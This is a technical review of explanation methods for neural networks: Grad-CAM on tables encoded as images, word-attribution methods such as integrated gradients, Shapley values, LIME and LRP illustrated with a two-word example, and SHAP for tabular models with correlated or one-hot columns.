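Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested VG-TIE on six public two-class datasets. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the classes. BarGraph draws a bar for each column. Combination adds two layers to the bars, one with the differences between the columns' values and one with a copy of the values.

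| | Diabetes | Parkinson's disease | Breast cancer | Biodegradable chemicals | Spam | Musk molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 768 | 195 | 569 | 1,055 | 4,601 | 476 |
| Columns | 8 | 22 | 30 | 41 | 57 | 168 |
| VG-TIE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Combination | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| BarGraph | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
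| DeepInsight with t-SNE | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| IGTD | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| TINTO with PCA | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

VG-TIE had the highest AUC on the Parkinson's disease, breast cancer and musk molecule datasets, but its lead was clear only on musk molecules. BarGraph, which doesn't place similar columns together, did nearly as well on most datasets, while the encodings that do often scored close to chance. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues attribute the poor results to random steps in those methods, but TINTO with PCA also did badly, and PCA has no random step. AUC values below 0.5 suggest a problem with the settings or the training, particularly as all encodings shared one small network with default settings. The comparison also includes no model trained on the original tables, so it doesn't show whether converting them to images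 helped.

For the diabetes data, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared five rankings of the eight columns. Two came from Grad-CAM and two from tree-based models, a random forest and XGBoost. The fifth used the number of lines at each column in the pictures. Glucose ranked first in all five, which makes medical sense because doctors diagnose diabetes by blood glucose.

The rankings differed below glucose. Insulin and skin thickness ranked fairly high by the count of lines but lower in the tree-based models. The number of pregnancies was high in the discriminative Grad-CAM ranking but low in the tree-based models and the count of lines. In the breast cancer data, all five rankings placed measurements of tumour size high, but both Grad-CAM rankings placed one texture measurement much higher than the count of lines did.

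The agreement on glucose is weak evidence that the heatmaps reflect the network's computation, because two methods that don't use the network also put glucose first. One is the count of lines, which doesn't use the diagnoses either. The other is a score that compares typical column values in the two classes, used in a related encoding in *TabSOM* (Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues, 2026). *TabSOM* leaves a comparison of Grad-CAM with SHAP to future work.

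Brightness alone could also produce part of the Grad-CAM rankings. If the heat were the same everywhere, $\phi_j$ would be proportional to brightness, and the discriminative ranking would favour columns whose values lie further from the mean in one class than in the other. Recomputing the rankings with uniform heat would show how much Grad-CAM adds.

Chushig-Muzo and colleagues did not run a deletion test on VG-TIE. A simple one would set a column to its mean, which removes its circle but can also change the connections between other columns. If the values in the sequence are 2, 2.5 and 3 and the tester sets the middle one to 0, it no longer blocks the view between the other two, and a new line of almost full brightness joins them. A fall in the prediction could then come from the missing column or from the new line. A tester could compare this with erasing the circle and leaving the lines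 in place, although the resulting picture would no longer correspond to any row.

### Small tables with categories

An image with only a few pixels contains little information for a convolutional network to use, so Gómez-Martínez and colleagues adapted IGTD to small tables that mix numbers and categories. Their method, LM-IGTD, adds noisy copies of the columns. It can add random amounts to the values in a numerical column. In a column with several categories, it replaces some entries with other categories from that column, and in a yes-or-no column, it sets some entries to a fixed value. In the three datasets they show, the copies mostly had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with the originals.

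The tests covered 12 datasets with 5 to 38 columns. On five of these datasets, the image network had a higher AUC than all four conventional models: a linear model, a support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training rows. On hepatitis, for example, the image network reached 0.838, compared with 0.798 for the nearest-neighbour model, the best of the four. The comparison didn't include random forests or boosted trees, which are usually stronger than a single tree.

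Gómez-Martínez and colleagues then drew Grad-CAM maps over pictures in which each column and its copies had the same colour. For hepatitis, the maps appeared to highlight steroid treatment, bilirubin and "protime", a blood-clotting measurement. For a dataset on teaching assistants, they appeared to highlight the course taught. The researchers identified these columns by eye and did not test them by deleting them.

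Heat on the "course" column doesn't show which course mattered. A greyscale picture gives each course its own shade, which imposes the same false order as integer codes. Changing a column in the original table would also change its copies, so a fair deletion test would have to change all of them together.

One version of LM-IGTD makes the heat map even harder to interpret because, before the network is trained, it estimates which columns are important and copies them into more pixels. If one column occupies 20 of 100 pixels and another occupies one, even randomly placed heat falls on the first 20 times as often. A reader could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the network relies more on the first column.

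### Finding genes

Gene data suit these encodings better, because they have thousands of related columns and a group of genes can be a useful answer. In *DeepFeature*, Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish ten types of cancer by the activity of 19,086 genes. They used CAM to find the active region in each sample's picture, combined the regions of all samples in a class, and listed the genes inside. A pixel could contain one gene, several or none, so they also developed Snowfall, which moves overlapping genes to nearby empty pixels.

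If the list was too long, they drew new pictures with only the listed genes, trained again and repeated the selection. With Snowfall, this reduced 5,228 genes to 1,806, and the network trained on those reached 97.9% accuracy. Without Snowfall, a list of 962 genes gave 97.6%. Logistic regression chose 1,051 genes, and a random forest using them reached 96.6%. These results show that CAM can produce a useful shortlist, but not that it chose better genes than logistic regression, because the final classifiers differed. They also don't show that the original network used the listed genes, since each accuracy comes from a newly trained model.

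Sharma and colleagues also checked the lists against known biological pathways. For all ten cancers, the version with Snowfall matched more cancer-related gene sets than logistic regression did. The layout may account for some of this advantage. Genes that are active together often belong to the same pathway, and the encoding puts them close together. A highlighted region around one useful gene would therefore include others from its pathway, even if the network did not use them. Randomly placed regions of the same size would be a suitable comparison.

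*DeepInsight-3D architecture for anti-cancer drug response prediction with deep-learning on multi-omics* describes a later version that averages the maps within each class instead of combining every active region. This should reduce the influence of a single unusual sample, since in DeepFeature one sample's active region is enough to put a gene on the class's list. The paper also warns that estimates can be unstable when genes far outnumber samples, and that a limited number of pixels can't represent every gene well.

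*Patient classification using single-cell RNA-sequencing data with deep learning convolutional neural networks* reports a similar use of IGTD and Grad-CAM for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The maps identified none of the genes known to drive the disease, but the genes they did identify agreed with an earlier analysis of differences in gene activity and belonged to processes that help the cancer cells survive. According to the paper, Grad-CAM's results were far more relevant to myeloma than SHAP's. This judgement is about plausibility, so it could be right even if SHAP described the network more faithfully.

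### A test with planted columns

A dataset with a known answer can test whether a method finds the right columns. Bazgir and colleagues generated artificial tables in which some columns had no effect, but used them only to compare prediction errors. Ersavas and colleagues did test the recovered columns. They generated 10,000 rows with 18,225 columns, of which 18,223 contained random numbers between 0 and 1. The other two differed between the classes:

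| | Column 20 | Column 17,998 | All other columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Class 1 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.00–1.00 |

Their method, DeepMapper, folds each row into a square of 135 by 135 pixels, with one column per pixel, and doesn't place similar columns together. After training a network, they scored the input pixels and averaged the scores over rows and repeated runs. The two planted columns scored clearly higher than all the others.

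The test is easier than the number of columns suggests, because either planted column separates the classes by itself. Comparing the class averages of each column would find both. Harder tests would use columns that matter only in combination, or plant a useful column beside a correlated one that has no effect. The second kind would directly measure how much the highlighting spills onto neighbouring columns when a layout places similar columns together.

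Ersavas and colleagues also didn't use Grad-CAM for this result. DeepMapper uses a ResNet-18 by default, and the standard version shrinks a picture of this size to a final feature map of 5 by 5 cells. Grad-CAM on that layer would have only 25 values for 18,225 columns, one for every 729, so it could not have singled out two of them. DeepMapper identified the two columns by tracing the score back to the input, where each pixel contained exactly one column.

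## Attribution methods that score words

Attribution methods for text can also score each input word, either by using gradients or by changing the text and running the model again. These methods can disagree even about a two-word text because they measure different things.

### Two words and four texts

Suppose a network scores how positive a text is from two inputs, $n$ for "not" and $g$ for "good". Each input is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and the score is

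$$f = g - 2ng$$

This network multiplies the contributions of its words, whereas the one in the earlier "not good" example added them, so "not" affects the score only when "good" is also present. The empty text and "not" alone both score 0, "good" scores 1 and "not good" scores −1.

The simplest method is to leave out one word at a time and subtract the new score from the original. If the original score is −1 and removing "not" changes it to 1, "not" gets −1 − 1 = −2. If removing "good" changes it to 0, "good" gets −1 − 0 = −1. The method takes one extra run of the model per word.

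Gradient times input needs only one backward pass. The gradient is $-2g = -2$ for "not" and $1-2n = -1$ for "good", and multiplying by inputs of 1 leaves these values unchanged. They match the scores from leaving words out because the model's score is linear in each input when the other is fixed.

Real networks are rarely so simple. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to $x$, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score by 1.

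For "not good", each method's word scores add up to −3, while the network's score is −1. Removing either word also removes their joint effect of −2, so both methods count it twice.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to avoid the problem of flat regions. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies this average by the distance the input has moved:

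$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with the flat region, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score.

For "not good" with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The gradient for "good" is $1-2\alpha$, which is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so it averages 0. The gradient for "not" is $-2\alpha$, which averages −1. "Good" therefore gets a score of 0 and "not" gets −1.

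These scores add up to −1, the difference between the scores of the text and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

At every point, the change in the score is the sum of the changes due to each input, so adding up these changes along the path gives the total change. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total for each explanation. For a translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

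They also applied the method to a network like Kim's that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The method identified "total number" as a sign of a numeric answer, which makes sense. It also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of a quirk in the training data.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. Let $v(S)$ be the score of a text that contains only the words in the set $S$. For a text of $d$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

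$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the score from adding word $i$ to the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those words come before $i$ if the words are added in random order, so the Shapley value is the word's average effect over all orders.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 1 to the score and "not" then adds −2. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "good" then adds −1. The averages are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", the same as with integrated gradients. An exact calculation for $d$ words requires scoring $2^d$ texts, more than a million for 20 words, so programs usually sample some of the orders.

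Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. In the earlier review with "dreadful" and "awful", max pooling took the larger of the activations 3 and 2.9. If we treat these activations as inputs, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give "dreadful" 3 and "awful" 0, because "dreadful" has the larger activation at every point on the path. The Shapley values are 1.55 and 1.45, because either word would produce most of the effect if it were added first. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

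LIME also runs the model on texts with missing words. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the altered text, and $w_i$ is the word's attribution. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of highlighted words small.

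The weights can change the scores. If all four texts in the example count equally, "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0. If each missing word halves a text's weight, the scores are −1.33 and −0.33. If the empty text has almost no weight, the scores approach −2 and −1, the same as those from leaving out one word at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that one choice of weights makes the linear model reproduce the Shapley values exactly, and that a popular version of SHAP uses those weights to estimate them.

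### LRP, AttnLRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network. At each unit, it divides the relevance $R_j$ among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij}$$

For example, if a unit adds contributions of 3 and −2 and has a relevance of 1, its inputs get 3 and −2. A common version adds a small constant to the denominator, because contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce very large scores. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes. The relevance in every layer is meant to add up to the score.

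Transformers also multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and value vectors. The rule above doesn't cover how to divide relevance between the two factors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half to each and adds special rules for the softmax and for normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) presents AttnLRP as gradient times input with altered rules for the backward pass, so one backward pass is enough.

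In the "not good" network, the direct contribution of "good" is 1 and the product contributes −2. If each factor gets half of the product's relevance, "good" gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" gets −1. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers treated attention weights as constants. If "not" acted only through an attention weight, they would give "good" −1 and "not" 0, so the explanation would not show the negation.

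DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input. It replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, then combines these ratios from the output back to the input. In the example with the flat region, this gives the correct value of 1 in a single pass. DeepLIFT's standard rules don't cover products of inputs, so its scores for "not good" would depend on an additional rule.

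Sundararajan and colleagues object that both LRP and DeepLIFT can give different explanations for networks that always produce the same output. Their example consists of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists LRP and DeepLIFT as meeting this requirement under their standard rules, but the example shows that they don't in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also counts both as failing it. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network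 reached its output than to someone who cares only about the output.

### Choosing a question

| Method | "not" | "good" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving words out | −2 | −1 | How does the score differ from that of the text without this word? |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | What would that difference be if the score were a straight line in this word? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1 | 0 | How much did this word contribute as all words grew from zero together? |
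| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | How much does this word add on average, over all orders? |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | −1.33 | −0.33 | What is this word's weight in a linear model of similar texts? |
| LRP, product split equally | −1 | 0 | How much of the score reaches this word under the chosen rules? |

An editor who wants to know which word to delete should use the first row of the table. Someone who wants to divide the score among the words needs a method whose values add up, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but the table shows that methods can also disagree when each is calculated correctly.

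A list of single-word scores also doesn't show how words interact. The zero for "good" is the sum of 1 from the word by itself and −1 from its half of the joint effect. A different network that ignored "good" and scored −1 whenever "not" was present would get the same integrated gradients and Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions.

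One remedy is to score pairs of words as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups of words. With pairs included, the index gives "good" 1, "not" 0 and the pair −2, which matches the network's formula. However, a 30-word text has 435 pairs, and the index still has to assign any effect that depends on three words to pairs or single words.

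### Baselines and paths for text

Integrated gradients explain how the model's output differs from its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the explanation. If the baseline is the text "good" instead of zero, "not" gets −2 and "good" gets 0. If it is the text "not", "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −1. Both pairs of scores are correct, but they divide different changes in the output, so a reader has to know the baseline to interpret them.

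A black image is a natural baseline for photographs, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. However, the earlier example of a shifted embedding showed that the position of zero in an embedding space is arbitrary, and a zero vector may be close to the vector of a meaningful word.

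The points between the baseline and the text are a further problem, because most of them don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the embedding of the word in the text, their method chooses one of its nearest neighbours. It then adjusts that neighbour's coordinates so that each lies between the word and the baseline, and repeats the procedure from the neighbour. If $x^k$ is the $k$-th point on the path from the baseline, the attribution of coordinate $i$ is

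$$\mathrm{DIG}_i \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k\big)$$

and the score of a word is the sum over its coordinates. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a variant that starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for the nearest word to each.

Sanyal and Ren ran deletion tests on three transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews. Their method beat ordinary integrated gradients and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The choice of nearby words explains only part of the gain. On IMDb, integrated gradients had a log-odds score of −0.446 (lower is better) and the best version of the new method scored −0.878, but a version that picked words at random from the whole vocabulary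 still scored −0.834.

All these tests used the embedding of the padding symbol as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated them with the mask symbol, which replaces hidden words when BERT and similar models are trained. The baseline mattered more than the path. With the mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than Sanyal and Ren's method in all nine combinations, for example 0.445 against 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST-2. The two tests seem comparable, because gradient times input, which needs no baseline, scored 0.112 on that combination in both papers.

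Enguehard also proposed moving one word at a time from the mask symbol to its embedding while the rest of the text stays in place. This method had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations. By completeness, a word's total before rescaling equals the score of the full text minus the score with that word masked, so the method approximates leaving each word out. For "not good" with a baseline of zero, it gives −2 and −1. Leaving words out directly gives the exact answer with one extra run per word, while Enguehard's calculation took 50 gradient steps per word, and up to five days for 2,000 IMDb reviews. Its good results are therefore evidence for leaving words out, the simplest method in the table, at least when the test also removes words.

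### Texts that nobody would write

Leaving words out, Shapley values and LIME all depend on scores for unnatural texts, as the deletion test does. In the example, the word "not" alone scored 0, but a network may never have learned a sensible score for it. If the network gave it −0.5 instead and scored the other three texts as before, including the full phrase "not good", the Shapley value would still change from −1 to −1.25 for "not" and from 0 to 0.25 for "good".

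Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for images with altered pixels. They found no test that could separate the effect of unnatural inputs from errors by the network or the attribution method, so they chose their method, integrated gradients, by mathematical requirements such as completeness. Integrated gradients still has the problem, because it also evaluates the network at points that don't correspond to real text.

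The mask symbol helps with models trained to handle it, but some models, such as GPT-2, have none. Another option is to fill each gap with a plausible word, but this requires a second model to produce the words, and it changes what the score measures. If "not" is removed from "the film was not good", the second model might fill the gap with "very" or "really". The score for "not" would then measure the difference between "not good" and "very good", instead of the effect of removing the negation.

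Tests can partly account for the damage that deletion does to the text by also deleting the same number of random words. If deleting a method's top-ranked words lowers the score much more than deleting random words does, damage to the text is unlikely to be the only reason. This check is less useful for comparing two good methods, because one method's deletions may leave the text looking stranger than the other's.

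### Tests with a known answer

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) avoided deletions by mixing sentences from documents of different classes, such as posts from newsgroups on different topics, into hybrid documents. A classifier predicted a class for each hybrid, and an attribution method scored a hit if its highest-ranked word for that class came from a document of the same class. They also used a grammatical task in which the network predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, which depends on the subject. Overall, LRP, DeepLIFT and a version of LIME adapted to text did best.

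Such tests need no human annotation, and each sentence is intact even though the document as a whole is odd. But a politics classifier might react to a word in a sentence about sport, and a faithful method would lose a point for highlighting that word. A hit also depends on only one word, so the test shows little about the rest of the ranking or about negative scores.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses a similar test for generative language models. Each of its 2,000 texts consists of a passage from a story, a passage from a science text and a question about the science. A good method should give high scores to the words that support the answer and low scores to the story. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the supporting words, and the test uses only the words that both marked.

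The attribution method that the paper introduces, HETA, combines three quantities. For each word $i$ it computes

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ follows attention from the word to the predicted token. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the word's embedding changes. $I_i$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the word is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5.

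HETA's curvature term is meant to capture interactions that a gradient misses, but the published formula only measures how each word's gradient changes as that word's own embedding varies. For the score of "not good", the term is zero for both words because the score is linear in each word's embedding. The interaction appears only in how the gradient for "good" changes with "not", which the formula leaves out. HETA's scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether a word made the predicted token more or less likely.

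On the mixed texts, HETA scored 4.80 with the model GPT-J, compared with 3.60 for the next best method and −0.34 for integrated gradients. These values are hard to interpret because a score above 1 should be impossible. According to the paper, the attributions for each text add up to 1, and the test subtracts the share on the story from the share on the supporting words. The science passage also always comes second, close to the question, so a method that favours recent words would do well. Swapping the two passages would check for this.

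HETA also led by a wide margin on Soft-NC, which is based on randomly removing words. With GPT-J on texts that require linking distant words, it scored 10.3, against 2.05 for the next best method. One of HETA's three terms already measures the effect of masking a word, which should raise its score on this measure. The comparison also lacks Huang and Chan's correction for the number of words each method keeps or removes. HETA may well be a good method, but these scores don't establish how much better it is than the others.

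### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to plain gradients. They score each token by the length of a gradient vector, which shows how much a small change to the token's embedding could affect the output:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $y$ is the model's final vector, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token, and $v$ is the direction of interest. There are three versions:

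- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen next token.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole set of probabilities most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself, because a longer $y$ makes the model more confident.

Each method needs only one backward pass. Semantic Scope's scores are lengths, which are never negative, so in the "not good" example it would give 2 and 1 and lose the signs.

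Liu and colleagues tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model predicted the last word of a story passage, which requires a long context. In the other, it predicted the last word of an English translation after reading the German original. For 1,000 texts per task, they replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

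Liu and colleagues then compared the best Scope with the better of two established methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Some of its leads were small, and the comparison favored the Scopes because the best was chosen from three Scopes but only two other methods. For the established methods, Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of each token's vector instead of the sum of its coordinates, so the test doesn't cover the signed scores these methods normally give.

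Integrated gradients did particularly badly with the larger Llama model. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason by examining the path from the zero baseline in a smaller Llama. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens, which language models tend to attend to heavily regardless of their content. These gradients dominated the average and hid the word that mattered. The same effect could explain integrated gradients' negative score in HETA's test, where the irrelevant story always comes first.

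Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with padding tokens in place of zero vectors. The table shows how much the log-probability fell for two of the 12 combinations. A larger fall is better.

| Method | Llama 3B, stories: zeros | Llama 3B, stories: padding | Gemma 4B, translation: zeros | Gemma 4B, translation: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
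| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

For Llama, the ranking hardly changed. For Gemma, integrated gradients fell from first place to joint last among the five methods, and Temperature Scope rose from last to first. The two runs differed only in what replaced the deleted tokens. Integrated gradients measured contributions from a baseline of zeros, so the test with zeros may have favoured the method, as the padding baseline probably did in Siwek and colleagues' test. Anyone choosing a method for a model should therefore test it on that model with more than one kind of replacement.

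## Attribution methods for tables

Most models for tables can't accept a blank, so an attribution method that treats a column as missing has to fill it with other values. The choice of those values can change which column appears important.

### Shapley values for columns

On tables, SHAP gives each column its Shapley value, the column's average effect on the score over all orders in which the columns could become known. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the result as

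$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

where $\phi_0$ is the model's average score over all rows and $\phi_j$ is the value for column $j$. SHAP therefore measures contributions from the average score and not from zero. In a linear model with independent columns, the value is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the column's coefficient and $\bar x_j$ its average.

Suppose a lender's score for refusal rises by 1.5 per missed payment and falls by 0.5 per 10,000 of income. The average applicant has missed one payment and earns 40,000. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of 60,000 gets 1.5 × 2 = 3 for missed payments and −0.5 × 2 = −1 for income, so the score is 2 above average. An applicant with no missed payments gets −1.5 for missed payments. Gradient times input would give zero, although a clean record counts in the applicant's favour.

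Aas and colleagues consider an exact calculation impractical beyond about ten columns. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples subsets of known columns and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. A subset of $s$ out of $M$ columns has the weight

$$k = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With ten columns, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a subset of one column and about 0.0014 to a subset of five. Very small and very large subsets therefore determine most of the result, and a modest sample of subsets is often enough.

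### Trees and one-hot columns

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a much faster way to calculate SHAP values for decision trees. When a split uses an unknown column, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows took each. It tracks what share of all column subsets reaches each leaf instead of processing the subsets one by one. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the time grows with $TLD^2$ instead of exponentially with the number of columns. A forest's values are the sums of its trees' values.

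Categories require more care. If a category occupies several one-hot columns, users often add up the columns' Shapley values, but the total can be wrong. Suppose a lender codes employment in two columns, "salaried" ($s$) and "self-employed" ($e$), with zeros in both for retired people. A third column, $m$, is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. The model computes

$$\text{score} = m\,e\,(1-s)$$

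The reference applicant is salaried, has no missed payment and scores 0. A self-employed applicant with a missed payment scores 1, and the score reaches 1 only when all three columns (two for employment, one for missed payments) have changed. If the columns change separately, each gets 1/3 of the credit, so employment gets 2/3 in total. If the two employment columns always change together, employment and missed payments get 1/2 each.

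The separate values partly reflect the model's scores for people who are both salaried and self-employed, and no such rows exist. A model that computes $m\,e$ gives every real applicant the same score as the model in the example, yet its separate values for employment add up to 1/2. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) therefore treats the columns of one category as a single unit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the separate values a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, which considers only orders that keep a category's columns together. In the example, the Owen value is 1/2 for missed payments and 1/4 for each employment column, which gives the correct total of 1/2 for employment.

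### Two identical columns

Correlated columns cause a deeper disagreement. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate it with two identical yes/no columns, A and B, each "yes" in half of the rows. The model uses only A and outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Its average output is 0.5, so a "yes" row scores 0.5 above average, and this difference has to be divided between A and B.

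Independent filling replaces a missing value with the value from a random row. Conditional filling picks only from rows that match the known columns, so if A is "yes" in every row where B is "yes", it fills a missing A with "yes" whenever B is known to be "yes".

| Columns known | Average score, independent filling | Average score, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
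| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

With conditional filling, whichever column becomes known first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

Independent filling shows which inputs affect the model's calculation, while conditional filling shows how much knowing a column tells us about the model's score. A model that uses only B makes the same predictions on every real row. Its independent values are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, but its conditional values are still 0.25 each.

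### The model or the data

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling on causal grounds. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the model. Changing the number entered for column A doesn't change the number entered for column B, so B should keep its usual distribution. With independent filling, a column that the model ignores always gets an attribution of zero.

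Aas and colleagues take the opposite view, because independent filling evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur. This can give strange results even for linear models. If A and B are 1 for yes and 0 for no, a model that computes A + 10(A − B) is correct on every real row, since A − B is always zero. Independent filling gives A 5.5 and B −5. Those numbers describe the formula accurately but would mislead anyone who wants to know how the model works on real people.

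Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* how a developer could exploit this. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the column for sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, its independent value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. A regulator who looked only at independent values might conclude that the retrained network no longer treated men and women differently. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) raises the same concern about hidden racial bias.

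Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scored columns to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when independent values ranked the columns. This follows from the formula for $\phi_j$. For this model, each independent value equals the fall in log odds from setting that column to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the risk faster.

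In their other test, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few columns from each correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes at each point in the ranking, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. A biologist looking for genes to test would want those genes included. When they fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated columns, even independent filling divided the credit among correlated genes.

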